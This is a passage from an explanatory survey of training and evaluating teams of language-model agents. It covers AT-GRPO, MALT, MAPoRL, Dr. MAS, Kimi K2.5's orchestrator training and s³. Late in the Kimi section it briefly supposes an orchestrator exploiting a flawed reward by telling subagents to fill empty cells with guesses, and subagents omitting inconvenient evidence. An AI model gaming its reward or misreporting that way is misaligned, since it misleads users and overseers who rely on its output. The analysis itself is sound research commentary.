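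| Task | Budget | Independent agents | Communicating teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3: 25 games with unexplained rules | limited actions per level for each agent | 2.2% solved (best of 5) | 8.0% solved (team of 5) |
| Packing irregular shapes into a rectangle | 3 hours | 0.883 filled (best of 60 agents) | 0.945 filled (best of 20 teams of 3) |
| The same, with a stronger model | 72 hours | 0.893 filled (best of 12 agents) | 0.922 filled (best of 2 teams of 4) |
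| Smallest program to recognise handwritten digits | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes (best of 4) | 1,957 bytes (team of 4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0: 89 command-line tasks | one attempt per agent | 62.4% solved (best of 2) | 60.7% solved (team of 2) |

In one of the games, LP85, none of 64 solo attempts succeeded, but teams of five solved it in 13 of 20 attempts. Park and colleagues then gave a single agent the combined action budget of a team of five. It cleared each level of LP85 in at most 10% of its attempts, and it never finished SB26, another game, which teams of five solved 15% of the time.

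This control may have been weak. At least one of the five independent agents cleared the first level of LP85 72% of the time, which implies that each cleared it about 22% of the time on a fifth of the budget. The lone agent apparently could not make good use of a longer session. The overall gain also came from only four of the 25 games. Solo agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 struggled with the games, but Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve them easily.

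They explain the gain with a simple model. Suppose a task needs *m* discoveries in a row, and agent *i* would take time *X*ᵢⱼ to make discovery *j*. Working separately, the agents finish when the fastest of them has made every discovery. If they share each one, the team moves on as soon as anybody makes it:

*T*separate = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ, *T*team = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

If a task has two stages, and one agent would need 2 hours for the first and 8 for the second while another would need 7 and 3, either agent alone would take 10 hours. If each does the stage it is faster at, the task takes 2 + 3 = 5 hours.

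The packing run that reached 0.945 followed this pattern. One agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent read the idea in the log and wrote its own version, which was fast enough to try every orientation of each piece and took the score past 0.90. A third extended the rule to count contact with the rectangle's walls too. Nobody had assigned these roles, and the agents divided the work according to who saw the next improvement.

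The model works only if agents can tell a real discovery from a false one. In the first three tasks, they could check their scores as they worked. On Terminal-Bench, they could see the result only after finishing, and the team did no better than two separate attempts, though Park and colleagues ran only two team trials. Sharing can also backfire if everyone copies the leader and stops exploring. Messages do little by themselves. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), more communication did not raise the reward of teams built on the two stronger models, and teams of the weakest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most of the messages were status reports to a lead agent that would receive each worker's results anyway.

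### Whether extra tokens explain the gains

Sceptics argue that teams win only because they use more compute, and some impressive results do shrink once the comparison is fair. In 2026, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that both approaches used comparable resources per flaw.

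The results of Park and colleagues are harder to dismiss in this way. Their teams of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but matching the teams' average success on the games took 33 separate agents, which used 4.9 times as many tokens as a team. In the three-hour packing task, 60 solo agents and 20 teams of three had the same total working time. That comparison is between the best solo run and the best team run, so it shows what a team can reach but not how reliably. Luck clearly played a part, since the two longer runs with the same model reached only 0.910.

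*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, although the two setups may have used different numbers of tokens.

So the objection is wrong as a general rule, but it holds under tight budgets. In the games, separate agents were ahead until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. When five agents shared one agent's normal budget of actions, they did worse than that agent alone. These results also don't show that fixed roles help, because Park and colleagues' agents had none.

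### What training might fix

Better instructions can correct a vague assignment, but they seem less able to improve how well agents work together. In 2026 Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Some prompts told the agents to form teams, others specified the types of team, and others put one agent in charge as chief executive. Every game was bad, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

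How the agents coordinated depended heavily on the model. Groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents produced many conflicting changes and merged few of them into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes. The prompts were the same, so the improvement must have come from the models, but this doesn't show that training them in teams caused it.

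Training on a team reward could in principle teach a lead agent how many helpers a question needs, or teach a member to insist on a fact that contradicts the group's view. The team would score higher when its members did these things, and engineers would not have to foresee every case in a prompt. Giving members separate weights might also make them less likely to share blind spots.

How much data such training needs depends on the task. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compared theoretically how many training examples a team of separate specialists and a single model need. The team has a clear advantage when the subtasks are independent, because the hardest one determines the number of examples. This advantage shrinks when each subtask depends on earlier ones, because the difficulties add up. Prompted teams already do well on independent subtasks, as in financial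 analysis. They struggle most on interdependent ones, where training separate specialists saves the fewest examples.

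## Coder and tester models trained together

A coder and a tester depend on each other more closely than agents that search separate sources. A good test shows the coder what to fix, but when a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) trained such pairs with a method called AT-GRPO. Both roles start from the same Qwen3 language model, with either 1.7 or 8 billion parameters.

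In the first turn, the coder writes a program and the tester writes a test, which is an input and the output the program should produce for it. The harness runs the program on the test and shows both agents any mismatch. Each agent then revises its work until the program's output matches the test, for up to four turns in total. During training, separate hidden tests check whether the program is correct.

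### Why the usual comparison breaks down

The group-relative method compares attempts at the same prompt. In a team, however, the coder's second prompt includes its first program, the tester's test and the result of running them. If the team attempts a problem four times, the coder gets the same first prompt each time but four different second prompts.

Suppose that in one attempt the coder starts its second turn with a program that passes 80% of the hidden tests and leaves it unchanged. In another attempt it starts with a program that passes 10% and raises this to 40%. If the algorithm compares the two second turns, the first gets a positive advantage and the second a negative one, even though only the second improved the program. The algorithm could instead compare only turns with identical prompts, but then each second turn would be in a group of one. Its score would equal the group's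 mean, so its advantage would be zero and it would provide no training signal.

AT-GRPO creates proper groups by branching at every turn:

1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidate answers to exactly the same prompt.
2. A program scores the candidates, and the algorithm calculates their advantages within this group.
3. The best-scoring candidate enters the team's history, and the work continues from there.

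Each group therefore contains the work of one agent at one turn ("AT" stands for agent and turn), so every turn needs its own score. The method also assumes that the candidate with the best score now is the best one for the final result. Zhao and colleagues prove that choosing it is optimal under this assumption, but the assumption can fail. For example, a test of a trivial case may be correct but give the coder nothing to fix. Training also uses the hidden tests to pick the best of four programs, so the agents practise in more favourable situations than they will meet in actual use, when they won't have those tests.

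### Team and role rewards

Each agent *i* receives a mixture of two rewards:

*r*ᵢ = α · *r*team + *r*own,ᵢ.

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments, whereas OpenAI Five's "team spirit" parameter gradually shifted weight from individual to shared rewards. In coding, the team reward is the fraction of hidden tests that the program passes. The coder's own reward is 0.1 if the program compiles, 0.1 more if it runs without crashing, and up to 0.8 more in proportion to the fraction of hidden tests it passes. The tester's own reward is 0.2 for a usable test and 0.8 if a known correct program passes that test.

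Suppose the program compiles and runs but passes only 25% of the hidden tests. The coder's total reward is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.65. Meanwhile the tester writes four candidate tests, two of them correct:

| Tester's candidates | Team reward | Own reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests with the right expected output | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | +1 |
| Two tests with a wrong expected output | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 | −1 |

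Training reinforces the good tests even though the program failed. With the team reward alone, all four candidates would have scored 0.25 and the tester would have learned nothing.

The example also shows that the team reward has no effect on the tester. This reward is the same for all four candidates, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. If the training followed the published algorithm, the tester learned only from its own reward, so it served the common goal only to the extent that the designers had chosen that reward well.

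This reward could encourage the trivial tests that *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester* warned about. Zhao and colleagues' appendix lists another term that rewards tests for catching deliberately planted faults, which would discourage trivial tests. But the weights in the appendix add up to 1.8 instead of the 1 that the formula requires, so it is unclear how much this term counted.

### Results and baselines

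Zhao and colleagues also trained pairs for planning and mathematics, in which one agent writes and runs Python while the other reasons or acts. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results as percentages. The two AIME tests are mathematics competitions, Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid. AT-GRPO here uses separate weights for each role.

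| Test | Single agent, trained | Team, untrained | Team, ordinary group-relative training | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
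| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The paper's headline result is that planning accuracy rose from 14.0–47.0% for a trained single agent to 96.0–99.5% for the team. The single-agent range excludes Sudoku, on which that agent scored 54%, but the team's 99.5% is its Sudoku score with shared weights. Both ranges are for the larger model only, and the smaller one reached just 11.5% on Sokoban.

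In coding, the larger model's team beat the trained single agent by 7.62 points on average, and the smaller model's team did so by 3.87. In mathematics, the average gains were 17.93 points for the larger model and 9.0 for the smaller. But prompting accounts for about two thirds of the larger model's gain in coding, since its untrained team was already 5.1 points ahead of the trained single agent. Training with AT-GRPO added another 2.6. The largest gain from training in mathematics was 20 points on AIME 2024, or about six problems out of 30.

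The new grouping mattered for coding and mathematics. Ordinary group-relative training left the team worse than before training on all six tests in those areas, while AT-GRPO improved it on all six, though by only 0.1 points on OlympiadBench. On Sudoku and Plan-Path, the ordinary method worked just as well as AT-GRPO.

The headline comparison between the team and the single agent measures the value of tools and feedback as well as teamwork. In planning and mathematics, the single agent worked without Python. The team's tool agent learned to write standard search algorithms, which can solve Plan-Path outright, and a single agent with Python might have learned to do the same. In coding, only the team could see what happened when its program ran.

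The single agent had as many turns as the team in planning, but it answered only once in coding and mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues let it revise its answer, it usually did worse. On LiveCodeBench, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent fell from 25.7% to 16.8%. It had no new information to use when revising, so the result doesn't show what it could have done with test runs. Every method received 150 training updates, but a round of coding training took about ten minutes for the team and five for the single agent. The comparison also had no best-of-*N* control.

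Comparing trained teams with untrained ones is fairer, because both had the same tools and turns. In Sokoban, the tool agent worked out a path for the box. Before training, the planner tried to walk that path itself and hit a wall. After training, it went behind the box first and then pushed, so it had learned how to use its partner's work.

The planning results depended only slightly on detailed hints in the reward. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only final success and correct formatting, a team with shared weights still solved 93% of Sokoban puzzles and 89% of Plan-Path tasks, compared with 96% and 93% with the hints.

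### One set of weights or two

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of each team, one with a single set of weights shared by all roles and one with separate weights for each role. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Test | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
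| LiveCodeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Models with separate weights did at least as well as those with shared weights on every coding test, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the difference between writing programs and writing tests. On OlympiadBench, the smaller model did better with shared weights. They suggest that the roles in mathematics overlap, so the agent that writes Python also benefits from practice at reasoning. That explanation fits the larger model less well, since it did better with separate weights on both AIME tests. In planning, sharing weights made little difference.

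Zhao and colleagues also swapped the roles of two 1.7-billion-parameter models that they had trained together on Plan-Path, and success fell from 96% to 6%. Because the swap changed only which model did which job, the drop is direct evidence that the models' weights had specialised. An untrained team using the same model scored 10%, so training may have made each specialist worse at its partner's job, or each may have kept answering in the format of its old role.

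A single shared model also reached 96% on the same task, with only its prompt specifying its role, so the swap doesn't show that specialists need separate weights. Mao and Perrault's private adapters mattered far more in Cleanup, where the agents had to work out for themselves who would do what, whereas here the designers had already assigned the roles.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the two Plan-Path agents alone and then paired them, the pair solved only 16% of tasks. Each agent had learned to solve the whole task without a partner, so neither had practised its role in the team. The gap between 16% and 96% therefore shows that practising with a partner helps, but it doesn't show that both models have to learn at the same time.

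### Credit for what teammates do next

AT-GRPO scores a test before the coder has used it. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) instead judged each agent's work by the final answers it led to. Its team of agents has a generator that answers a question, a verifier that criticises the answer and a refiner that writes the final version. For each training question, the generator wrote three answers, the verifier wrote three critiques of each answer, and the refiner wrote three final versions for each critique, making 27 final versions in all.

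The value of a critique is the fraction of its three final versions that are correct. The value of an initial answer is the average value of its three critiques, so if seven of the nine final versions are correct, the answer's value is about 0.78. Any value above 0.5 counts as good, so a wrong initial answer can count as good if it is easy to repair.

Motwani and colleagues then used these labelled examples to train a copy of the model for each role. They trained each copy separately, but the examples came from work passed between the roles. This suggests that specialists can be trained separately if they train on the kind of input their teammates will give them.

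On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained team with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.25% using a majority vote over three runs, or nine model outputs per question. A debate with the same number of outputs scored 52.0%, and the untrained team with voting scored 53.5%. Replacing any one specialist with its untrained version lowered the trained team's score to between 54.25% and 55.25%, so all three contributed. Without voting, however, the trained team scored 52.25%, barely above the untrained team's 51.75%, and it did slightly worse than the untrained team on a set of school mathematics problems.

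*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar forward-looking reward to train debating agents. A separate model scores each answer by estimating whether it is correct. An agent's reward combines the score of its current answer with the average score of all the agents' later answers, so an agent can gain by helping the others improve.

They argue that training one agent at a time is not enough, and illustrate this with a simple game. Suppose that acting alone pays 0.6 in a round, sharing an unfinished idea pays 0.4, and if both agents share, each gets 1 in the next round. Sharing is worth its cost only if the partner shares with probability of at least

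(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

An agent that trains beside an uncooperative partner therefore learns not to cooperate. In longer simulated games, agents tended to avoid cooperation even when their partner had a fixed strategy of cooperating 50–70% of the time, while two agents that adapted to each other cooperated much more. This argument comes from a model of collaboration. The main experiments with language models don't test it directly, because they compare jointly trained agents with untrained ones.

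Those experiments do provide good evidence that joint training can improve how agents use one another's answers. Park, Han and colleagues trained agents to judge whether one statement follows from another, then tested groups of three on school mathematics. A vote over their opening answers was right 67.7% of the time. After two rounds of discussion, the trained agents reached 72.0%, while untrained agents fell to 64.0%. In a separate check without discussion, trained models did no better than untrained ones on the tasks they had been trained on, so the training had not simply made them better at the subject.

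The debaters in *MAPoRL* all have the same job, though, and giving models different jobs may matter more than training them. Zhao and colleagues report 81.0% accuracy for *MAPoRL*'s trained debaters and 84.4% for their own untrained pair of models, one of which could run Python, on the same school mathematics problems and with the same base model.

### One average for unlike roles

MAGRPO, a method by Liu and colleagues, stays closer to a pure team reward. *History Matters* (2026) describes using it to train several language models to write and code together over several turns. According to Mao and Perrault, every agent gets the same advantage, calculated from the team's result, while Zhang describes a separate comparison for each agent. The two calculations give the same answer if every agent acts equally often in every attempt.

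They can differ widely when some agents act only in certain attempts. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent for more evidence or an answer agent to finish. Suppose six of eight attempts at a question succeed, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The verifier calls the search agent only in the three attempts that are going badly, and one of those succeeds.

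| Attempts with a search | Advantage, using the whole team's average | Advantage, using the search agent's own average |
|---|---|---|
| The one that succeeds | +0.58 | +1.41 |
| Each of the two that fail | −1.73 | −0.71 |

With the team's average, the search agent's advantages average about −0.96. Over many samples this offset cancels out, but in any single update it pushes down whatever the agent happened to write. Feng and colleagues show that, leaving aside a usually small correction, the average squared size of an agent's updates grows by the factor

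(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ².

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the whole group, and μₖ and σₖ are the same statistics over only the steps where agent *k* acts. The factor is about 2.1 in this example. It grows as an agent's typical rewards move further from the team's, and very large updates can undo what the model has learned. *Dr. MAS* uses each agent's own μₖ and σₖ, which brings the factor back to 1.

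The table shows average accuracy in per cent before and after this change. The mathematics team has a solver and a verifier, and the search team has the three agents described above.

| Task and model size | Single agent, trained | Team, shared weights | Team, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 55.9 | 56.8 → 59.0 | 57.5 → 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 56.6 | 57.8 → 62.3 | 58.1 → 60.7 |
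| Search, 3B | 32.5 | 34.8 → 36.7 | 34.5 → 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | 42.1 | 41.5 → 42.5 | 28.0 → 43.8 |

The choice between a single average for the whole team and separate averages made the largest difference for the 7-billion-parameter search team with separate weights. With a single average, the team learned to stop calling the search agent. It recovered with separate averages, but beat the trained single agent by only 1.7 points. Much as with AT-GRPO, neither shared nor separate weights was consistently better.

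Separate models let developers choose a different size for each role. Feng and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter model as the verifier and used 3-billion-parameter models for searching and answering. Accuracy stayed almost the same, and the estimated running cost fell by 41.8%.

Unlike AT-GRPO, *Dr. MAS* doesn't need a score for each turn, so it can learn from the final result alone. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

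## Kimi K2.5: training the coordinator and freezing the specialists

AT-GRPO and *Dr. MAS* aim to improve how credit is divided among members that are all learning. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, avoided much of the problem by training only one member of the team. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that learns to create subagents and assign them work while the subagents' weights stay fixed. Zhang considers this the clearest public example of trained orchestration.

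### How the orchestrator divides a task

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. In the mode that Moonshot calls Agent Swarm, the orchestrator can search, browse and run code itself, and it also has two tools for delegating:

1. One tool creates a subagent. The orchestrator chooses its name and writes its system prompt, which sets out its role and limits.
2. The other assigns a task to a subagent. The orchestrator can start several subagents at once, and each sends back a single message when it finishes.

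Nobody fixes the roles in advance. Kimi's launch announcement gives a physics researcher and a fact checker as examples, and states a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. The roles are a form of context-level specialisation, since the subagents differ in their instructions and histories. Moonshot illustrates the variety of roles with a word cloud, but doesn't measure whether a "fact checker" would handle a job differently from a "physics researcher".

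In one demonstration, the agents turned 24 hours of video game recordings into a web page. The orchestrator created 32 subagents to analyse one file each, and later nine more to cut clips. Most of the agents were therefore doing the same job on different material. The orchestrator's written reasoning refers to instructions, stored in a file, to use parallel subagents for large videos, so the decision to delegate was partly Moonshot's.

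### The case for freezing the subagents

Moonshot's first reason for freezing the subagents is ambiguous credit, since the team's result doesn't show which subagents worked well. Freezing them leaves far fewer actions to credit. In Moonshot's BrowseComp tests, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. With the same limits in training, a team with five subagents could take up to 515 steps, but the algorithm would have to assign credit only for the orchestrator's 15.

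The other reason to freeze the subagents is that training them alongside the orchestrator is unstable, because what the orchestrator has learned about them goes out of date as they change. For example, it might learn that they can't handle long financial filings, and keep splitting filings up after the subagents have learned to read them whole. Moonshot instead treats the subagents' reports as observations from the environment, much like search results. The reports still vary between attempts, but the subagents' underlying ability stays the same.

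The frozen subagents are copies of the model saved earlier in its training. To save computation, Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and larger ones later.

The orchestrator still has to learn from one result whether it divided the task badly or a subagent made a mistake. Moonshot reports no comparison with subagents that learn alongside the orchestrator. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, instead trained every member of a team on one shared advantage.

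### Three reward terms

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ *r*parallel + λ₂ *r*finish + *r*perf.

The last term, *r*perf, scores the result of the whole task. Used alone, it can lead to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. A new orchestrator delegates badly, so working alone may earn more reward at first. Training then reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator never gets enough practice to delegate well. A router that keeps choosing the same few experts gets stuck in a similar way.

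The term *r*parallel prevents this by rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents. But the orchestrator could collect this reward by creating dozens of subagents without dividing the task meaningfully, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The term *r*finish counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

Moonshot doesn't give the values of λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose both start at 0.2, *r*parallel is 1 whenever the orchestrator delegates, and *r*finish is the fraction of subtasks completed. The orchestrator makes four attempts at a hard question and gets it wrong every time:

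| Attempt | *r*parallel | *r*finish | Reward early in training | Advantage early in training | Reward at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Creates ten subagents that complete nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Divides the question, and the subagents complete every part | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Does the same again | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.15 | 0 |

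The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. Moonshot doesn't divide it by the standard deviation, which avoids the extra weight that the usual group-relative method gives to very easy and very hard problems. With *r*perf alone, all four advantages would be zero. The additional terms let the orchestrator learn something about delegating before it can answer the question.

Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the result is rewarded. This matters because *r*finish rewards completed subtasks whether or not they were useful, so an orchestrator could earn it by handing out trivial jobs. Once λ₂ reaches zero, doing so no longer increases the reward, but *r*perf doesn't penalise it either, as long as the final answer is right.

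Moonshot also encouraged delegation by generating training tasks that a lone agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not include instructions to delegate. The orchestrator's accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. Moonshot wanted the orchestrator to learn whether to delegate as well as how, but tasks chosen to favour delegation offer little evidence that it learned when to work alone.

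### Latency along the longest chain

Moonshot limits the length of an attempt by counting critical steps, which are the steps on the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. The orchestrator works in stages *t*, and in each stage it either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents:

critical steps = Σₜ ( *S*main,ₜ + maxᵢ *S*sub,ᵢ,ₜ ).

Here *S*main,ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, usually one, and *S*sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number subagent *i* takes. Only the subagent with the most steps counts, because the others finish while it is still working.

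The same calculation can be done with minutes as the unit. Suppose a question needs ten independent two-minute searches. A team also needs one minute to plan and two to merge the findings, while a single agent can skip both steps.

| Arrangement | Planning | Longest subagent | Merging | Time until the answer | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, ten searches in sequence | – | – | – | 20 | 20 |
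| Five subagents, two searches each | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| Five subagents, one with six searches and four with one each | 1 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 23 |
| Ten subagents, one search each | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 23 |

Five subagents with equal shares finish the work 20 / 7 ≈ 2.9 times as fast, not five times, because planning and merging can't run in parallel with the searches. An uneven split loses most of the gain. Doubling the subagents to ten saves only two more minutes, and an eleventh would save nothing. If each search depended on the result of the one before, delegation would lengthen the task from 20 minutes to 23.

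The limit on critical steps therefore rewards the orchestrator for dividing work evenly and keeping dependent work together. It does not stop the orchestrator from wasting tokens, because an unnecessary subagent adds no critical steps unless it takes more steps than all the others.

### Scores and speed against one agent

*Kimi K2.5* compares the team with the same model working alone on three tests. WideSearch requires gathering many items of information from different sources, and its score falls for both missed and false items. Moonshot's own test covers jobs such as reading over 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words. Scores are percentages.

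| Test | One agent | One agent that can clear its history | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp that Moonshot emphasises comes from how it handled the lone agent's history limit. The agent could hold 256,000 tokens of history, and Moonshot counted any task that went over the limit as a failure. A simple rule that discards the history once it gets too long raised the agent's score to 74.9%, closing about four fifths of the gap with the team. The remaining gap of 3.5 points comes from a single run of the test.

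The subagents' separate histories ease the same problem, as they do in Anthropic's research system. On WideSearch, the single agent had no way to clear its history, so part of the team's 6.3-point lead may come from having separate histories. Moonshot designed its own test to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is less surprising.

Moonshot did not match total tokens or report how many each side used. On WideSearch, the orchestrator and each subagent could take up to 100 steps. Moonshot also did not include a best-of-*N* control. By the rule from *PACE*, these results can't establish a gain from teamwork, because the team may have used more resources.

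The evidence on speed is stronger but also limited. On WideSearch, Moonshot measured how long each set-up took to reach a given score. In its relative units, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 for a score of 30% to over 7 for a score of 70%, while the team's rose from 0.6 to 1.6. The team was 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Moonshot calls the team's time nearly constant, although it more than doubled.

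Kimi's announcement describes the same saving as a reduction in critical steps, which it equates with cutting elapsed time by a factor of up to 4.5. Steps and time may not fall by the same factor, because a slow download and a quick search each count as one step. The announcement also claims that running time fell by 80% in internal tests, a fivefold speedup, but doesn't describe the tasks.

### What the subagents bring from earlier training

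This stage trains only the orchestrator, teaching it to delegate. Any ability the subagents have to search well, report honestly or help the team comes from the model's earlier training on ordinary tasks. Because only the orchestrator learns from the team's reward, the subagents don't meet even the weakest condition for a common goal during this stage. They serve the team's goal by following the orchestrator's instructions, and only as far as those instructions serve it.

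Frozen subagents can't learn to exploit a flawed reward, but the orchestrator can, and obedient subagents may then carry out its plan. For example, if the reward depended only on a table having no empty cells, the orchestrator could learn to tell subagents to fill the gaps with guesses. Training also can't correct a frozen subagent that leaves out inconvenient evidence. The orchestrator can only learn to ask for that evidence or send a second subagent to check.

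The subagents may also have been frozen only during training. In Moonshot's tests, they too ran on Kimi K2.5. If they used the orchestrator's final weights, orchestration training had changed them without any reward for how well they did their own work.

It is also unclear how much the training added beyond what prompting could achieve. Anthropic had already prompted a lead agent to divide research among subagents. There is no control that tests K2.5 with the same delegation tools before orchestration training. Zhang separates orchestration into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Among the methods surveyed up to May 2026, Zhang found none that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

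### Later systems

Kimi K2.6 raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. It also previewed Claw Groups, a feature for coordinating agents from different vendors, which could bring weight-level specialisation into such teams. Moonshot has not disclosed how K2.6's training differed from K2.5's. Zhang treats the figures for both models as company claims that nobody outside the company has reproduced.

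DeepSeek, another developer of open models, evaluates its model on multi-agent work in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). After initial training on text and images, the model went through what DeepSeek describes as a standard recipe with no new algorithm. It learned from examples, then by reinforcement learning, and finally by distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of others. DeepSeek attributes the substantive changes to its data, especially automatically generated tasks and environments for agents.

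*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* tested this model on eight tasks, comparing about 100 separate agents with ten teams of ten. Teams led at every budget on three tasks, but on one of them the lead shrank from 11% with 10 agents to 2% with 100. Three tasks were ties. Separate agents led by about a point on a formal mathematics task, and they led on a browser security task until both sides reached the maximum score. In one of the ties, a turn limit stopped the separate agents after about 8 hours instead of 12, so they might have won without it. This is a weaker result for teams than the paper's main one, and it doesn't show what DeepSeek's training contributed.

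*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) tests the case for freezing more directly. It starts with a team of research agents trained on examples and compares three ways of continuing with reinforcement learning. Training only the orchestrator made the team less accurate on BrowseComp than it had been at the start, and so did training every agent on the team's advantage. The method that worked, LEAD-RL, also trained every agent, but adjusted each subagent's credit according to a label of how useful its report had been.

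| | Everyone trained, shared credit | Everyone trained, credit adjusted for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.00% | 73.49% |
| Reports judged helpful | 21.15% | 31.52% |
| Reports judged harmful | 13.84% | 9.87% |
| Critical steps per question | 323 | 244 |

The failure of shared credit supports Moonshot's worry about ambiguity, but freezing the subagents did not solve the problem in this experiment. The experiment did not replicate Moonshot's full method, which also used temporary rewards for delegating and finishing. The starting team's accuracy lay between the two scores in the table, so LEAD-RL improved it by less than 2.5 points. LEAD-RL had a larger effect on speed, cutting the starting team's critical steps by 39.5% without any explicit penalty for taking longer.

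## s³: teams without assigned roles

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator decides which subagents to create and what each should do. In *s³*, published in November 2026, Jha, Faria and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI instead trained teams of identical small models with no leader, roles or turn order. They wanted to see whether the agents would learn to organise themselves.

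### Messages and the team reward

The members of a team share one set of weights. Each works on its own copy of the task, with a budget of about 8,000 tokens, and can't see its teammates' reasoning or actions. It has one tool for sending messages to one or all of its teammates and another for reading messages. The agents work at the same time, and the harness notifies an agent when a message arrives. The agents get new random names on each attempt, so they can't settle on a convention such as letting agent 1 lead.

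The prompt gives them some help by explaining the shared goal, suggesting useful kinds of message and, in one of the two tasks, including an example of a message to the whole team.

The team receives a single reward:

*R* = *S* · (1 − 0.25 · min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed)).

Here *S* is 1 if at least one agent gets the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its token allowance gets 0.875, and one that succeeds using all of it gets 0.75. A failed team gets 0 however many tokens it used, because penalising failed teams for using tokens would reward a struggling team for giving up early.

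*S* is the maximum of the members' individual results. Suppose one of four agents has the right answer. If the other three also reach it, the maximum stays at 1, but the sum rises from 1 to 4 and the average from 0.25 to 1. Using a sum or an average would therefore reward the team for solving a problem it had already solved. Jha and colleagues add that a sum gives larger teams a higher value just for their size, and that an average encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree.

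The maximum does share a drawback with best-of-*N*, which is that a user needs a way to pick out the right answer.

### Pooling numbers and searching a maze

In the pooling task, each agent receives one number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent has to submit the complete list in order. A single agent could easily sort the numbers if it had them all, so the task measures whether agents can exchange information reliably.

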